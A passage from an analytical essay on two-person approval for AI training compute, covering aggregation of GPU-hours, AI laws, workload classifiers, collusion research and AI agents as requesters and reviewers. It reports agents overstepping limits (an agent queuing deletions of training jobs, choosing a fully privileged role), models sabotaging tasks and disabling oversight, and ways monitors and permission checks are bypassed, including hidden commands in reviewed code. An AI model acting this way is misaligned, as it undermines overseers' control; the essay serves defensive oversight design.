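After the hold, the approver should ask about the work without presuming misconduct, and any approval should cover the rest of the search. The approver might allow up to 60 versions at up to 300 GPU-hours each (18,000 in total), all within 30 days and from the same starting weights. Training any version for longer would need a new approval, because it would change the search into a larger run.

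The project that filled the 800-chip Japanese cluster shows why approvals need to cover groups of jobs. At full use, the cluster would supply 576,000 GPU-hours in 30 days. Jobs of 128 chips or fewer used about 27% of the GPU-hours over the whole project, and at that share they would use about 154,000 in those 30 days. Approving those hours in blocks of 10,000 would take about 15 decisions a month. One monthly budget with a list of the planned experiments would be easier for the team and would help the approver understand the work better.

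The budget should still limit the compute used for each model. Otherwise, the team could get approval for 154,000 GPU-hours of small experiments and use all the hours on one run.

### How AI laws add up training compute

California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act both count the total compute used to develop a model, rather than the compute used by each job. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications by the developer. If a company pretrains a model with 7 × 10²⁵ operations and then uses 4 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the law covers the model even though neither stage exceeds the threshold.

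Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The Act's introductory text says this total includes compute for work intended to improve the model before deployment, such as pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Inference that produces training data can therefore count towards the threshold.

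Training stages after pretraining can use a lot of compute. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites a report that xAI used roughly as much compute for Grok 4's reinforcement learning as for its pretraining. Counting only pretraining would have missed about half of the compute used in the two stages.

Both laws count training by model, not within a time window. The running total of unreviewed hours works the same way, so a pause between training stages makes no difference. But the legal total may be complete only after the company has done most of the training, while a scheduler has to add the requested hours before each job starts.

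The laws also leave out the compute used to run a finished model. Ord notes that using ten times as much inference on a task can improve performance as much as three to ten times as much pretraining. A company should therefore include large inference jobs in the totals for each person and project.

### Caps, model histories and workload classifiers

A cap on total unapproved use is the simplest protection. Heim and colleagues point out that a customer's total compute is an upper bound on any single workload. If a company allows each person 50,000 unapproved GPU-hours in 90 days, nobody acting alone can complete a larger unapproved run in that time, regardless of how they divide it into jobs or label them. The scheduler can calculate the total from the chips it assigned, without relying on data from the jobs themselves.

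*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes a related test for treaties. A data centre would keep a register of what its chips had done, and inspectors would check it. The data centre would show that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a forbidden run.

At a large company, even a small share of unexplained compute could be enough for a large run. A cluster of 100,000 chips supplies 72 million GPU-hours in 30 days. If the company can account for 95% of them, the other 3.6 million would still be enough for 48 medical runs. Accounting for compute across the whole company therefore cannot replace limits on each person. Small fine-tuning jobs still need the separate rule based on the weights they open.

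Model histories are more precise because they connect jobs that contribute to the same model and leave out unrelated experiments, but they depend on complete records. The key service can record which protected weights each job opens, and the storage system can reject new weights that lack a record of the job that made them. To check a record, a company could rerun part of the declared training and compare the results, a method Scher and Thiergart discuss.

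An accurate history of every known model would not reveal a model left out of the records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats verifying how declared models were made and checking that no large use of a known cluster went undeclared as separate problems for inspectors. A company could use model histories for the first task and caps on unapproved use for the second.

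Workload classifiers try to infer what a chip is doing from measurements such as its power use. They could show that a job labelled as inference was actually training. Published tests have produced high accuracy:

- Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine measurements that Nvidia chips already provide, taken once a second. Across nine chip models, their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, and wrongly labelled 3.06% of the other work as training.
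- Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current drawn by one H200 chip. They separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, using five-second recordings and testing on AI models that the classifier had not seen.
- Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, compared one chip's current with recordings of the work its operator had declared. The system detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically after three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

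Accuracy was lower in some tests where people had disguised the training. Kimpson's test also used a model with only 168 million parameters.

False alarms would be a serious problem on a large cluster. Suppose staff submit 28,000 jobs in a week, 20,000 of which are not training. If Rahman and Tajdari's error rate applied to whole jobs, the classifier would wrongly flag about 610 of the 20,000. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 an hour. Heim and colleagues warned that even the 5% error rate of earlier classifiers might be too high in practice.

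Kimpson's method also depends on the reference recordings. When the recordings left out idle time, which the operator had declared, the monitor raised an alarm almost continuously while the chip was idle. When they included training, whether by mistake or on purpose, the monitor could miss hidden training without showing any sign of a fault. A company using this method should have two people supervise the recordings, and should regularly run a known training job to check whether the monitor detects it.

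Even a perfect classifier would show only that eight jobs were training, not whether they were training the same model. When it flags a job, someone should therefore check the job's declared purpose and starting weights. If the job is training, the company can add its hours to the model's total and hold the next job when that total exceeds the threshold.

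## Whether the second person is independent

A scheduler can verify that a second person signed an approval, but not that the person judged the request freely. Suppose a company has 50 eligible approvers, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly agreeing to a particular harmful request. A requester who knows which of them to ask will succeed if at least one would agree:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

If software picks one approver at random, the chance falls to 1%. If it picks two and both must agree, the chance is 0.01%.

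The 39% figure is correct only if the requester can find the willing person without anyone reporting the search. The 1% figure is for a single attempt. If the requester could withdraw a refused request and try again with a new approver, the chance of success would rise to 9.6% within ten attempts, so each new approver should see the earlier refusals.

The 0.01% assumes that the two approvers' mistakes are unrelated. If each wrongly agrees with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their decisions, then:

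chance that both agree = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

| How approvers are chosen | Chance that the harmful request passes |
|---|---|
| Requester picks one of 50 | 39% |
| Software picks one | 1% |
| Software picks two, ρ = 0 | 0.01% |
| Software picks two, ρ = 0.1 | 0.11% |
| Software picks two, ρ = 1 | 1% |

Even a weak correlation can make a pair of approvers 11 times as likely to fail as two independent ones. At a correlation of 1, the second approver adds no protection. Two approvers might make correlated decisions because they are loyal to the same executive, fear the same manager or rely on the same misleading test report.

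The 1% figure is an illustration, since the real figure will vary with the request and the people. The 1% figure also combines inattention, collusion and deference to a superior, which need different remedies.

### Inattention

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check high-risk drugs before a patient gets them. Alain Koyama and colleagues reviewed the evidence for this practice in 2020 and found 13 studies, only three of them good quality. One of those three linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third measured only how often staff followed the rule. None of the 13 examined whether patients suffered less harm. The team concluded there was not enough evidence to say that two checks work better than one.

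One likely reason is that the second check is often not independent of the first. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. If the second nurse already knows the answer and confirms it, the check is "primed". In a study published in 2021, Johanna Westbrook and colleagues watched nurses give more than 5,000 doses at a children's hospital. The nurses usually carried out the required second check, but only about 1% of these checks were independent. Primed checks were little better than having one nurse check alone.

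Suppose a careful reader misses 20% of the faults in requests. If two such readers check independently, 4% of the faults get past both. But if the second reader trusts the first and misses 80% of the faults the first one missed, 16% get past both.

Nurses check doses for slips many times a shift, and each check has a correct answer. Someone who approves training runs gets fewer requests and answers a vaguer question. The hospital evidence therefore applies best to frequent, routine approvals, such as edits to prompts.

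An approval tool can make checks more independent. It could ask the approver to estimate a job's GPU-hours from the size of the model and the data before showing the number requested. If a job needs two approvers, the tool could hide the first approver's decision until the second has recorded theirs. The company could also insert test requests with deliberate faults and see who approves them, much as airport scanners add images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. The scheduler would refuse to run the test requests even if they were approved.

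Approvers may also have a social reason not to look closely. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment in which people could report their performance honestly or cheat for money, and a leader chose how often to check. Participants saw leaders who checked less often as more moral, trustworthy and competent, and trusted them with more money in a later game. In a second study, leaders gained this goodwill when the cheating was collaborative, but not when it came at their expense. An approver who shares in a team's success could similarly become popular by approving everything. Checking seems less like a personal accusation if the company requires the same checks for every request.

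### Collusion

In Europe, people often call two-person approval the "four-eyes principle" and recommend it to prevent corruption. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested it on 192 people in Munich and found that it made corruption more common.

One participant, the client, could send a bribe to another, the official. An official who accepted could then spend 4 units of play money on a favour that gave the client 16 units and cost outsiders 24. In some sessions the outsiders were other participants, and in others the loss reduced a donation to Doctors Without Borders. The same people played together for ten rounds, and the instructions did not mention corruption.

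With one official, 25% of the possible corrupt deals succeeded. In other groups, two officials both had to agree to the deal. Officials who disagreed could see each other's choice, decide again and then exchange messages for a minute. With two officials, 47% of deals succeeded when each received the full bribe, and 42% when they split it. If the two had decided independently at the single official's rate, about 6% would have succeeded.

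This result applies only partly to engineers. In the game, an official could take the bribe and do nothing in return, which counted as a failed deal. Schikora found that pairs were better at keeping a profitable exchange going over many rounds, so some of the increase came from officials returning the favour more reliably. That part does not apply to an engineer, who delivers the favour by approving the harmful job. The experiment still shows that a second person's veto does not guarantee more refusals.

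Communication between the two officials may explain much of the problem. Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, compared pairs of officials who could chat for 30 seconds with pairs who could not. Without the chat, each official accepted about half of the bribes, and both accepted in 25% of cases, as independence predicts. With the chat, the individual rate barely changed, at 52%, but both accepted in 41% of cases. In the formula above, the correlation rose from zero to a little under 0.6. The study was a student's seminar project in which 177 participants were rewarded with snacks and the harm to society was a torn sheet of blank paper. It is weak evidence about serious wrongdoing, but it shows that conversation can link two people's decisions.

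Horten also describes an experiment by Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, who required two potential bribers to agree and did not let them communicate. Pairs paid fewer bribes than individuals when they played repeatedly, but not when they played once. In an experiment that Frank and colleagues ran in China and Germany, groups of three could talk, and requiring them to agree did not reduce corruption. The experiments also differ in other ways, so the difference in results may not be due to communication.

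Engineers cannot review a complicated job without asking questions about it. The company can have them put the questions and answers in the request, where other people can read them. If a job needs two approvers, each should record a decision before discussing the job with the other.

Shared rewards can also encourage collusion. Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, had pairs in Germany roll dice in private. The first person reported a number, and the second saw it, rolled and reported another. If the reported numbers matched, each person received that many euros. Honest pairs would match 16.7% of the time, but the pairs reported matches in 81.5% of rounds. People who rolled twice on their own reported matches in 55% of rounds.

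When the second person received a fixed €1, the rate fell to 41.5%, still far above what honesty would produce. Fixing the first person's pay instead had almost the same effect. These results suggest that an approver's bonus should not depend on whether the project launches, but also that some people will lie to help a partner even when they gain nothing themselves.

Later experiments broadly support the finding. Weisel and Shalvi obtained similar results with 236 people in the United Kingdom. *The collaborative roots of corruption?* (Wouda, Bijlstra and colleagues, 2017) repeated the main test and emphasised the importance of context. It found a similar but smaller effect, according to *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment*. *Collaborative Settings Increase Dishonesty* (Du, Ma and colleagues, 2021) studied pairs who sat face to face. *Easier Together* (2024)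 compared two games with the same payoffs and found that people were more willing to take part in bribery, which requires two people to agree, than in embezzlement, which one person can commit alone.

*Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) provides the broadest evidence, combining data from 10,923 participants in 123 experimental groups. People lied more when their partners lied, and lying increased as a task went on. They lied less in field studies than in laboratories, and less when their lies hurt someone else. The last two findings give some reason to expect better behaviour from engineers approving a dangerous job. Also, nobody punished lying in any of the included tasks, whereas an engineer who signs a false approval leaves a permanent record and could lose their career.

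Fraud investigators see collusion regularly. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, collects cases of employees defrauding their employers. In its 2022 report, 58% of cases involved two or more people. In its 2024 report, the median loss was $75,000 when one person acted alone, $135,000 for two people and $329,000 for three or more. Losses may be larger because collusion defeats separation of duties, or because large frauds need more people. The ACFE's figures cover only discovered frauds, and mostly concern money, so they can't show how often two engineers would conspire to start a training run. But collusion is common enough in these cases that a company should plan for it.

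### Deference to a superior

An approver may see that a request is wrong and agree anyway because it comes from someone powerful. In 1966, Charles Hofling and colleagues reported an experiment in which a stranger claiming to be a doctor telephoned 22 hospital nurses. He told each to give a patient an unfamiliar drug at twice the maximum dose printed on the label. The drug was a harmless substitute, and 21 of the nurses were ready to give it when an observer stopped them.

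Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson ran a similar test in 1977, using a drug that nurses knew well and letting them consult colleagues. Only two of 18 nurses were ready to comply. Both experiments are small and old, but the nurses were in a similar position to an approver who gets a call from an executive. The results suggest that approvers are more likely to refuse if they understand the request and can ask someone else about it.

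People can also defer for months. In 2000, executives at the telephone company WorldCom told accountants to make false entries that hid costs. Two of them, Betty Vinson and Troy Normand, planned to resign, but stayed after the chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, reassured them. In 2002, internal auditors led by Cynthia Cooper found suspicious entries. Sullivan asked Cooper to delay the audit, but she went to the board's audit committee instead. WorldCom then announced that it had improperly recorded about $3.8 billion of costs.

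Auditors call it management override when the managers responsible for a control bypass it or tell their staff to ignore it. American and international auditing standards require auditors to treat override as a risk at every company, however honest its managers seem. Auditors must test accounting entries, look for bias in managers' estimates and ask why the company made any large, unusual transactions. These tests can expose an override afterwards, but they don't stop a manager from overriding a control.

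At an AI company, the hardest case is a chief executive who wants to run a job that the approver has refused. The chief executive might press the approver to reconsider, fire the approver, or change the policy so that the job no longer needs approval. The power to fire approvers also undermines random assignment, because the chief executive can keep replacing those who refuse until somebody agrees.

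US President Richard Nixon did this in October 1973, when he ordered the attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and left office. The next official in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order.

### Choosing approvers

Random assignment is probably the easiest way to guard against collusion. Software can exclude the requester's team and anyone who reports to the requester, then pick at random from the remaining qualified people. If the chosen approver is away, the software should pick again without letting the requester choose.

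Finding enough qualified people is difficult. Perhaps only eight of the 50 approvers understand large training runs well enough to judge one. Under the earlier assumptions, a dishonest requester who could choose freely among those eight would have a 7.7% chance of finding a willing approver. In such a small group, everyone probably also knows everyone else. The company could pick one approver from the eight specialists to judge the technical plan, and another from the larger group to check who will receive the model and why.

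Rotation is another common recommendation. The draft standard from Thiergart and colleagues repeats NIST's advice that organisations consider rotating two-person duties to reduce the risk of collusion. Gross, Leib and colleagues (2018) tested something similar in *Ethical Free Riding*, using a version of the dice game with 372 people in Amsterdam. Some participants kept the same partner for 30 rounds, some had to change partners every three rounds, and others could choose whether to change.

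When people could choose, liars tended to leave honest partners and stay with other liars. Pairs of liars asked to separate only 3.5% of the time. Honest people did not reliably avoid liars either. Honest participants who rolled first asked to leave in 46% of cases when none of their partner's numbers had matched theirs, but in only 11% when all three had. Three matches almost certainly meant the partner had lied, and the honest participant profited from those lies.

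Forcing people to change partners made it harder for liars to coordinate. Only 9% of lies earned the maximum payment, compared with 38% when pairs stayed together. People in permanent pairs also became more likely to lie after their partner had lied, but people who kept changing partners did not. However, the total gained by lying was only 15% lower with forced changes, a difference that could have been due to chance. Rotation probably makes a long-running arrangement between two engineers harder to keep up, but this experiment does not show that it would greatly reduce the damage.

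Rotation also brings in approvers who know less about the project. Choosing approvers at random from a group of 50 provides much of the same benefit, since a requester would get any particular approver only about once in 50 requests and could not count on returning a favour.

Thiergart and colleagues would also require at least one specially vetted custodian to take part in any two-person operation on protected weights. Vetting might make each approver less likely to be disloyal. But the draft leaves open whether private companies can vet people well enough to resist the most capable governments, and it gives the limits of private vetting as a reason to require two people.

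### Protecting an approver who refuses

An approver from the requester's department may depend on the requester's manager for pay and promotion. For large jobs, at least one approver should report to a different executive, perhaps the head of security or finance. This protects against pressure from a research director but does little against pressure from the chief executive, who manages all the other executives.

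A protected right to refuse therefore has to limit what the chief executive can do. The company could require the board's consent before anyone dismisses, demotes or reassigns an approver who has recently refused a large request. Approvers should be able to take a disputed request directly to a board member, as Cooper did at WorldCom. They should also know that managers will not count refusals against them or measure their performance by how many requests they approve.

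The Sarbanes-Oxley Act gives outside auditors similar protection. At listed companies, the audit committee appoints the auditor, sets its pay and oversees its work, so executives cannot on their own dismiss an auditor who challenges them. The committee must also give employees a confidential way to raise concerns about accounting.

Reporting channels can also discourage collusion. In *Scientific American*, Leib suggests that companies act on early signs of dishonesty and forgive people who report wrongdoing they took part in. An approver who regretted helping a requester could then report it and be forgiven, and the requester would have to worry that the approver might do so.

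For the largest actions, such as removing a major safeguard from the most capable model, the company could require approval from the board or someone outside the company. Directors can dismiss the chief executive, which no employee can do. But they meet infrequently, may know little about training runs and often depend on the chief executive for information. Directors should decide only a few requests a year and hear from staff who do not work for the requester. An outside approver does not depend on the company for a career, but might still hesitate to refuse a client that can end the contract.

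A board may also have less power in practice than it has formally. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Almost all of the company's employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him then left the board. A director deciding whether to refuse a popular chief executive would have to consider that episode.

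### Whether a leader could remove the protections

A determined leader could still abolish all of these rules but, as Forethought argues, others would then have a chance to object. Removing them can also harm the leader. Nixon had the prosecutor removed, but the resignations caused such an outcry that he had to accept a new prosecutor, and he resigned as president within ten months. If he could have stopped the investigation by quietly changing a setting, far fewer people would have known there was anything to oppose.

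A company can use its software to make removing an approver slower and more visible. For example, the software could immediately notify the board and every current approver of any change to the list of approvers, but delay the change for 14 days. It could also bar new approvers from deciding requests that someone had already refused. A chief executive who dismissed an approver on Monday could not then have a more obedient replacement approve the job on Tuesday. The administrators who run the scheduler would have to refuse any order to shorten the delay, so they need the same protection from dismissal as the approvers.

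Delay and publicity help only if the people who receive the notice can act on it. Directors chosen for their loyalty might ignore it, and employees might support the leader, as OpenAI's did. Delay and publicity would also achieve less if AI agents administered the cluster and approved its jobs, because fewer people would be able to refuse.

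## AI agents as requesters and reviewers

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line. Agents now write most of the code and launch some of the experiments at leading AI companies, so an approver may have to judge a request that an agent wrote.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. Before Claude Code came out in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put his company's share at roughly 80%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026). Google said that AI generated 75% of its new code, up from 25% in October 2024, and that human developers then reviewed it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is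 now written by AI*.

In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which agents studied whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and the scoring method, and the agents designed every experiment. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of compute. At $3 per GPU-hour, $18,000 would buy 6,000 GPU-hours, so an entire agent-run research project could stay below an approval threshold of 10,000 GPU-hours.

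Agents sometimes work directly on the cluster too. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little context. Claude tested one setting at a time and found the cause in about two hours. An agent with that much access could do a lot of damage by mistake, so a company should restrict its agents as carefully as its human administrators.

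### Two accounts, one person

Suppose an engineer, Ana, directs one agent that writes a training program and another that reviews it. A scheduler that checks only that the requester and approver have different accounts would start the job, even though Ana is the only person who knows about it.

The company can prevent this by giving every agent its own account and recording who is responsible for it. That should include whoever started the agent, can edit its instructions or holds its credentials. For jobs that need a second person, the scheduler's gate would then apply two more rules:

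```
if approval.approver is not a person:                  REFUSE
if approval.approver is responsible for job.requester: REFUSE
```

The table shows how many people have agreed to a request in five cases.

| Who prepared the request | Who approved it | People who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ben | Two |
| Ana's agent, on her instructions | Ben | Two |
| Ana's agent, on her instructions | Ana | One |
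| Ana's agent, on her instructions | Ben's agent, without telling Ben | One |
| An agent acting on its own initiative | Ben | One |

In the last case, someone other than Ben should adopt the request before he approves it. Otherwise, Ben would be the only person to have judged whether the job should run.

GitHub adopted similar rules in 2025. When it launched its coding agent, a developer who asked the agent for a change could not give the required approval for that change. GitHub's AI reviewer could leave comments, but these did not count towards the required approvals. However, GitHub had a setting that allowed automated workflows to approve changes. A company that relies on human approval should keep such settings off and require two people to turn them on.

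SLSA's two-person rule for source code counts only humans as trusted persons. The rule has an exemption for automated tools, but an AI reviewer whose instructions one engineer can edit would not qualify for it.

Many older rules do not mention agents. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, found that most US government rules on insider risk refer to "a person" or "personnel", so they may not cover AI. Yet an agent can have what makes an insider dangerous, namely authorised access and the ability to do harm with it, intentionally or not. In experiments, models have sabotaged tasks and tried to disable oversight. Pistillo and colleagues caution that deployed models will not necessarily behave the same way, but recommend testing and continuously monitoring them.

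Agents can also start other agents, which makes it harder to trace a request back to a person. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, argues that any authority an agent passes on should be explicit, limited and auditable. For example, if Ana gives an agent 200 GPU-hours and it starts four others, all five should share the 200 hours, and each agent's record should lead back to Ana.

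Permissions that expire after a fixed time are less effective for agents because agents act quickly. Tallam cites research that recommends limiting the number of actions instead. If an agent can submit ten jobs a minute and its permission lasts an hour, it could submit 600 jobs before the permission expires. A permission limited to 20 jobs would stop it after two minutes.

### Reviewers that share blind spots

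As with human approvers, a second AI reviewer adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Two copies of the same model with the same instructions will tend to miss the same dangerous requests. Running a model again can catch its random errors, but not a type of danger it never learned to recognise. A model from another developer may have different weaknesses, although similar training data could give it some of the same ones.

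Agents may also check less carefully when they work in a team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

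The teams' programs were less safe than the single agent's. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases they caught was 59 percentage points lower. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, and about five and one for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the model's general ability or from its results on another task.

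Srinivasan and colleagues then required a reviewer to approve each programmer's work before the programmer could finish. They tried separate reviewers, programmers reviewing each other's work, and review by the project manager. They also told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap, and neither did a group chat.

On the sepsis task, teams seem to have done worse mainly because each agent concentrated on its own part. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it endangered patients or try to fix it. Across the five models, the single agents' programs caught 24 percentage points more cases on average. Accounting for these three behaviours reduced the difference to four points.

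The most reliable remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any file, and to have the project manager write a safety specification before dividing the work. This made the teams about as safe as the single agent on the sepsis task. On the news task, it did the same for most models but closed only part of the gap for one.

These experiments used only Claude models, and none of the agents was trying to deceive the others. The results still suggest that it is risky to divide the review of a training run among agents that separately check its code, data and settings. One reviewer should be responsible for the complete request. An agent in that role may share the other agents' blind spots, so a large run also needs a person's approval.

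### More requests than people can read

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but someone still has to review the code. At eight times the volume, an engineer who used to spend an hour a day on reviews would need eight hours a day. Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck.

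In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms and found that reviews took longer after the firms adopted coding agents. Reviewers also wrote more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

GitHub had no record of a review for 96.5% of the about 1.8 million changes that OpenAI's Codex agent submitted there and that projects accepted over eight weeks (Amplifying, 2026). Many of these changes may come from personal projects with only one developer, but even in a sample from company-owned or more popular projects, a person other than the author had reviewed only 28.6%.

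People may also approve requests without reading them properly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the actions Claude Code asked permission to take. Most of those actions were probably safe, so the figure alone does not show that users were careless.

Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During each tester's coding session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, which uses an AI model to review each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

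Human review added very little to the automated check. The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the check missed, or about 5%, which was well below their overall rate. Together, the check and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. This suggests that the commands the model failed to recognise were also hard for people to recognise.

The testers were working on code that was not their own and had to answer many routine requests. Someone who approves a few large training runs a week should be more careful. Anthropic also found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3% of its requests for individual actions. Users may have rejected many plans because they wanted something different rather than because they saw a danger, but they were evidently reading the plans. A company should therefore ask an approver to judge an agent's overall plan,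 and use software to keep the agent's actions within it.

### How much an AI reviewer catches

An AI model at Anthropic reviews every proposed code change before it can enter the codebase. When Anthropic tested the model on old changes, it found about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website. The company's engineers had missed those bugs.

The check on Claude Code's actions has also prevented some harm. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, the groups of programs that Kubernetes manages, and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. The check flagged the commands before they ran. In another case, someone asked for read-only access to billing information, and the check caught the agent choosing a role with full administrative control.

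Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the check with artificial attacks. After Anthropic improved the check, it missed 7% of attacks, down from 12%. But Tallam cites another study in which Claude Code's permission system missed 81% of unauthorised actions in deliberately ambiguous cases. In the same study, 36.8% of actions that changed something never reached the check because the agent took them by editing files. To prevent this, a company has to apply the same check to every way of taking a protected action.

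The results vary so much partly because some cases are harder to judge than others. A command that deletes a database is easier to recognise as dangerous than a training run that is slightly too large for its stated purpose. Approvers of compute jobs will often face the harder kind, so the 89% figure is probably too optimistic for that work.

### Confined environments for agents' experiments

A company can reduce the number of reviews by letting agents experiment where their mistakes can do little harm. The draft SL5 standard from Thiergart and colleagues does this by dividing an AI company's secure network into two parts. Only tested and signed code may run in the "Weight Enclaves", which hold the systems with direct access to the most sensitive weights. The draft also bans interactive coding there, so neither a person nor an agent could write code and run it immediately.

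Outside the enclaves, agents may run experiments whose code has not passed full human review, but only in confined physical or virtual machines with limited privileges. For example, an agent might try 200 ways to train a small model without asking anyone. Fine-tuning a protected model with the best method would require access to the weights, so the agent's code would first have to pass testing and signing.

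Confinement limits what an experiment can reach but not how much computing it uses, so the scheduler still has to enforce quotas, approval thresholds and aggregation rules in the confined area. The draft, by its own account, does not yet include measures specifically for misaligned AI, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend.

### Three ways to use an AI reviewer

A company can use AI to advise a human approver, to decide which requests people see, or to approve small requests by itself. A compromised AI reviewer has a different effect in each case.

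| Design | Who is accountable | What fails if the reviewing model is compromised |
|---|---|---|
| AI review added to human approval | The person who signs the approval | The approver may get false reassurance but can still refuse |
| AI triage | The approver for requests sent to people; the owner of the triage rules for the rest | A harmful request may never reach a person |
| AI approval alone for low tiers | The owner of the tier's rules and the person responsible for the requesting agent | Any request within the tier's limits can go through |

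The safest choice for large training runs and new weights is to add AI review to human approval. The main danger is that the approver will trust the model's verdict and stop checking the request. As with two human approvers, the approval tool can hide the model's findings until the person has recorded a decision, then let them reconsider. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, even after making the automated check its default.

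Triage saves more time. Tallam describes a system that let agents carry out 79.5% of actions on their own, blocked 14.4% and sent 6.1% to people. At those rates, a company with 28,000 requests a week would have people review about 1,700 and let about 22,000 through automatically.

To check the triage model, people could also review a random 2% of the requests it passed, or about 445 a week. If a compromised model let through ten harmful requests, this sample would have an 18% chance of including at least one of them. Random checks can reveal a fault that lasts for months, but are unlikely to catch a single harmful request. Ordinary software should therefore send every job above the approval threshold, and every job that opens protected weights, to a person, whatever the model recommends.

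Multi-party approval requires a second person to agree, so AI approval alone does not qualify. An AI reviewer can still be a useful check on work that would otherwise need no approval, such as small experiments in a confined environment. The scheduler should calculate total usage and enforce the limits itself, so that a compromised reviewer cannot approve a larger job or let someone exceed a cap by splitting the work into smaller jobs.

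Someone might compromise an AI reviewer by changing its weights or instructions, or by hiding commands to the model in a program it reviews. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues addresses attacks on AI code review, among other threats. The company should require two people to approve any change to the reviewer, and keep the reviewer from changing the scheduler's rules. It should also give the reviewer a signing key that the scheduler accepts only for low-tier requests, so that the reviewer's signature cannot start a large training run if the model fails.

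## Effects on speed and on failed changes

The best-known evidence on approvals comes from DORA, a Google Cloud research programme that surveys people who build and run software. Its surveys suggest that sign-off by an outside board, a common form of approval, slows software teams down without making their releases more reliable.

DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* used answers from almost 1,000 people to sort teams into four levels, based on how often they released changes, how long a finished change took to reach users, how many changes failed, and how quickly the team recovered. A change counted as failed if it degraded the service and needed a remedy such as a rollback. The best teams released several times a day, and at most 15% of their changes failed. The worst released between once a month and once every six months, and 46% to 60% failed.

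Respondents were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest group if their organisation required a senior manager or an outside body, such as a change advisory board, to approve significant changes. The lowest group made up 12% of the sample. If half of respondents worked under such a process, this ratio would put about 17% of that half in the lowest group, compared with about 7% of the other half. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. Respondents who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times as likely to be in the top group.

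DORA's explanation is that slow approval leads teams to release larger batches less often, and its data supported this. Suppose a team makes two changes every working day and an approval board meets every two weeks, so each release contains 20 changes. If each change has a 2% chance of a fault, about a third of releases will contain at least one fault, and the team will have to work out which of the 20 changes caused it.

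The survey can't establish that boards cause poor performance, so DORA's conclusion that adding approvals makes things worse is too strong. Respondents described their own organisations at a single point in time, and an organisation with unreliable software may have set up a board because of its failures. DORA also recruited people through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on, so the sample probably over-represents teams that already knew DORA's methods.

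Companies' own records show a similar pattern. Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, reviewed over a million technology changes that financial firms made in 2019, as described in Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021). Firms that released often and automated the process had higher success rates. HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) notes that advisory boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and that some had never rejected one. Yet 3.8% of major changes led to incidents, compared with 1.6% of all changes, according to Pinsent Masons.

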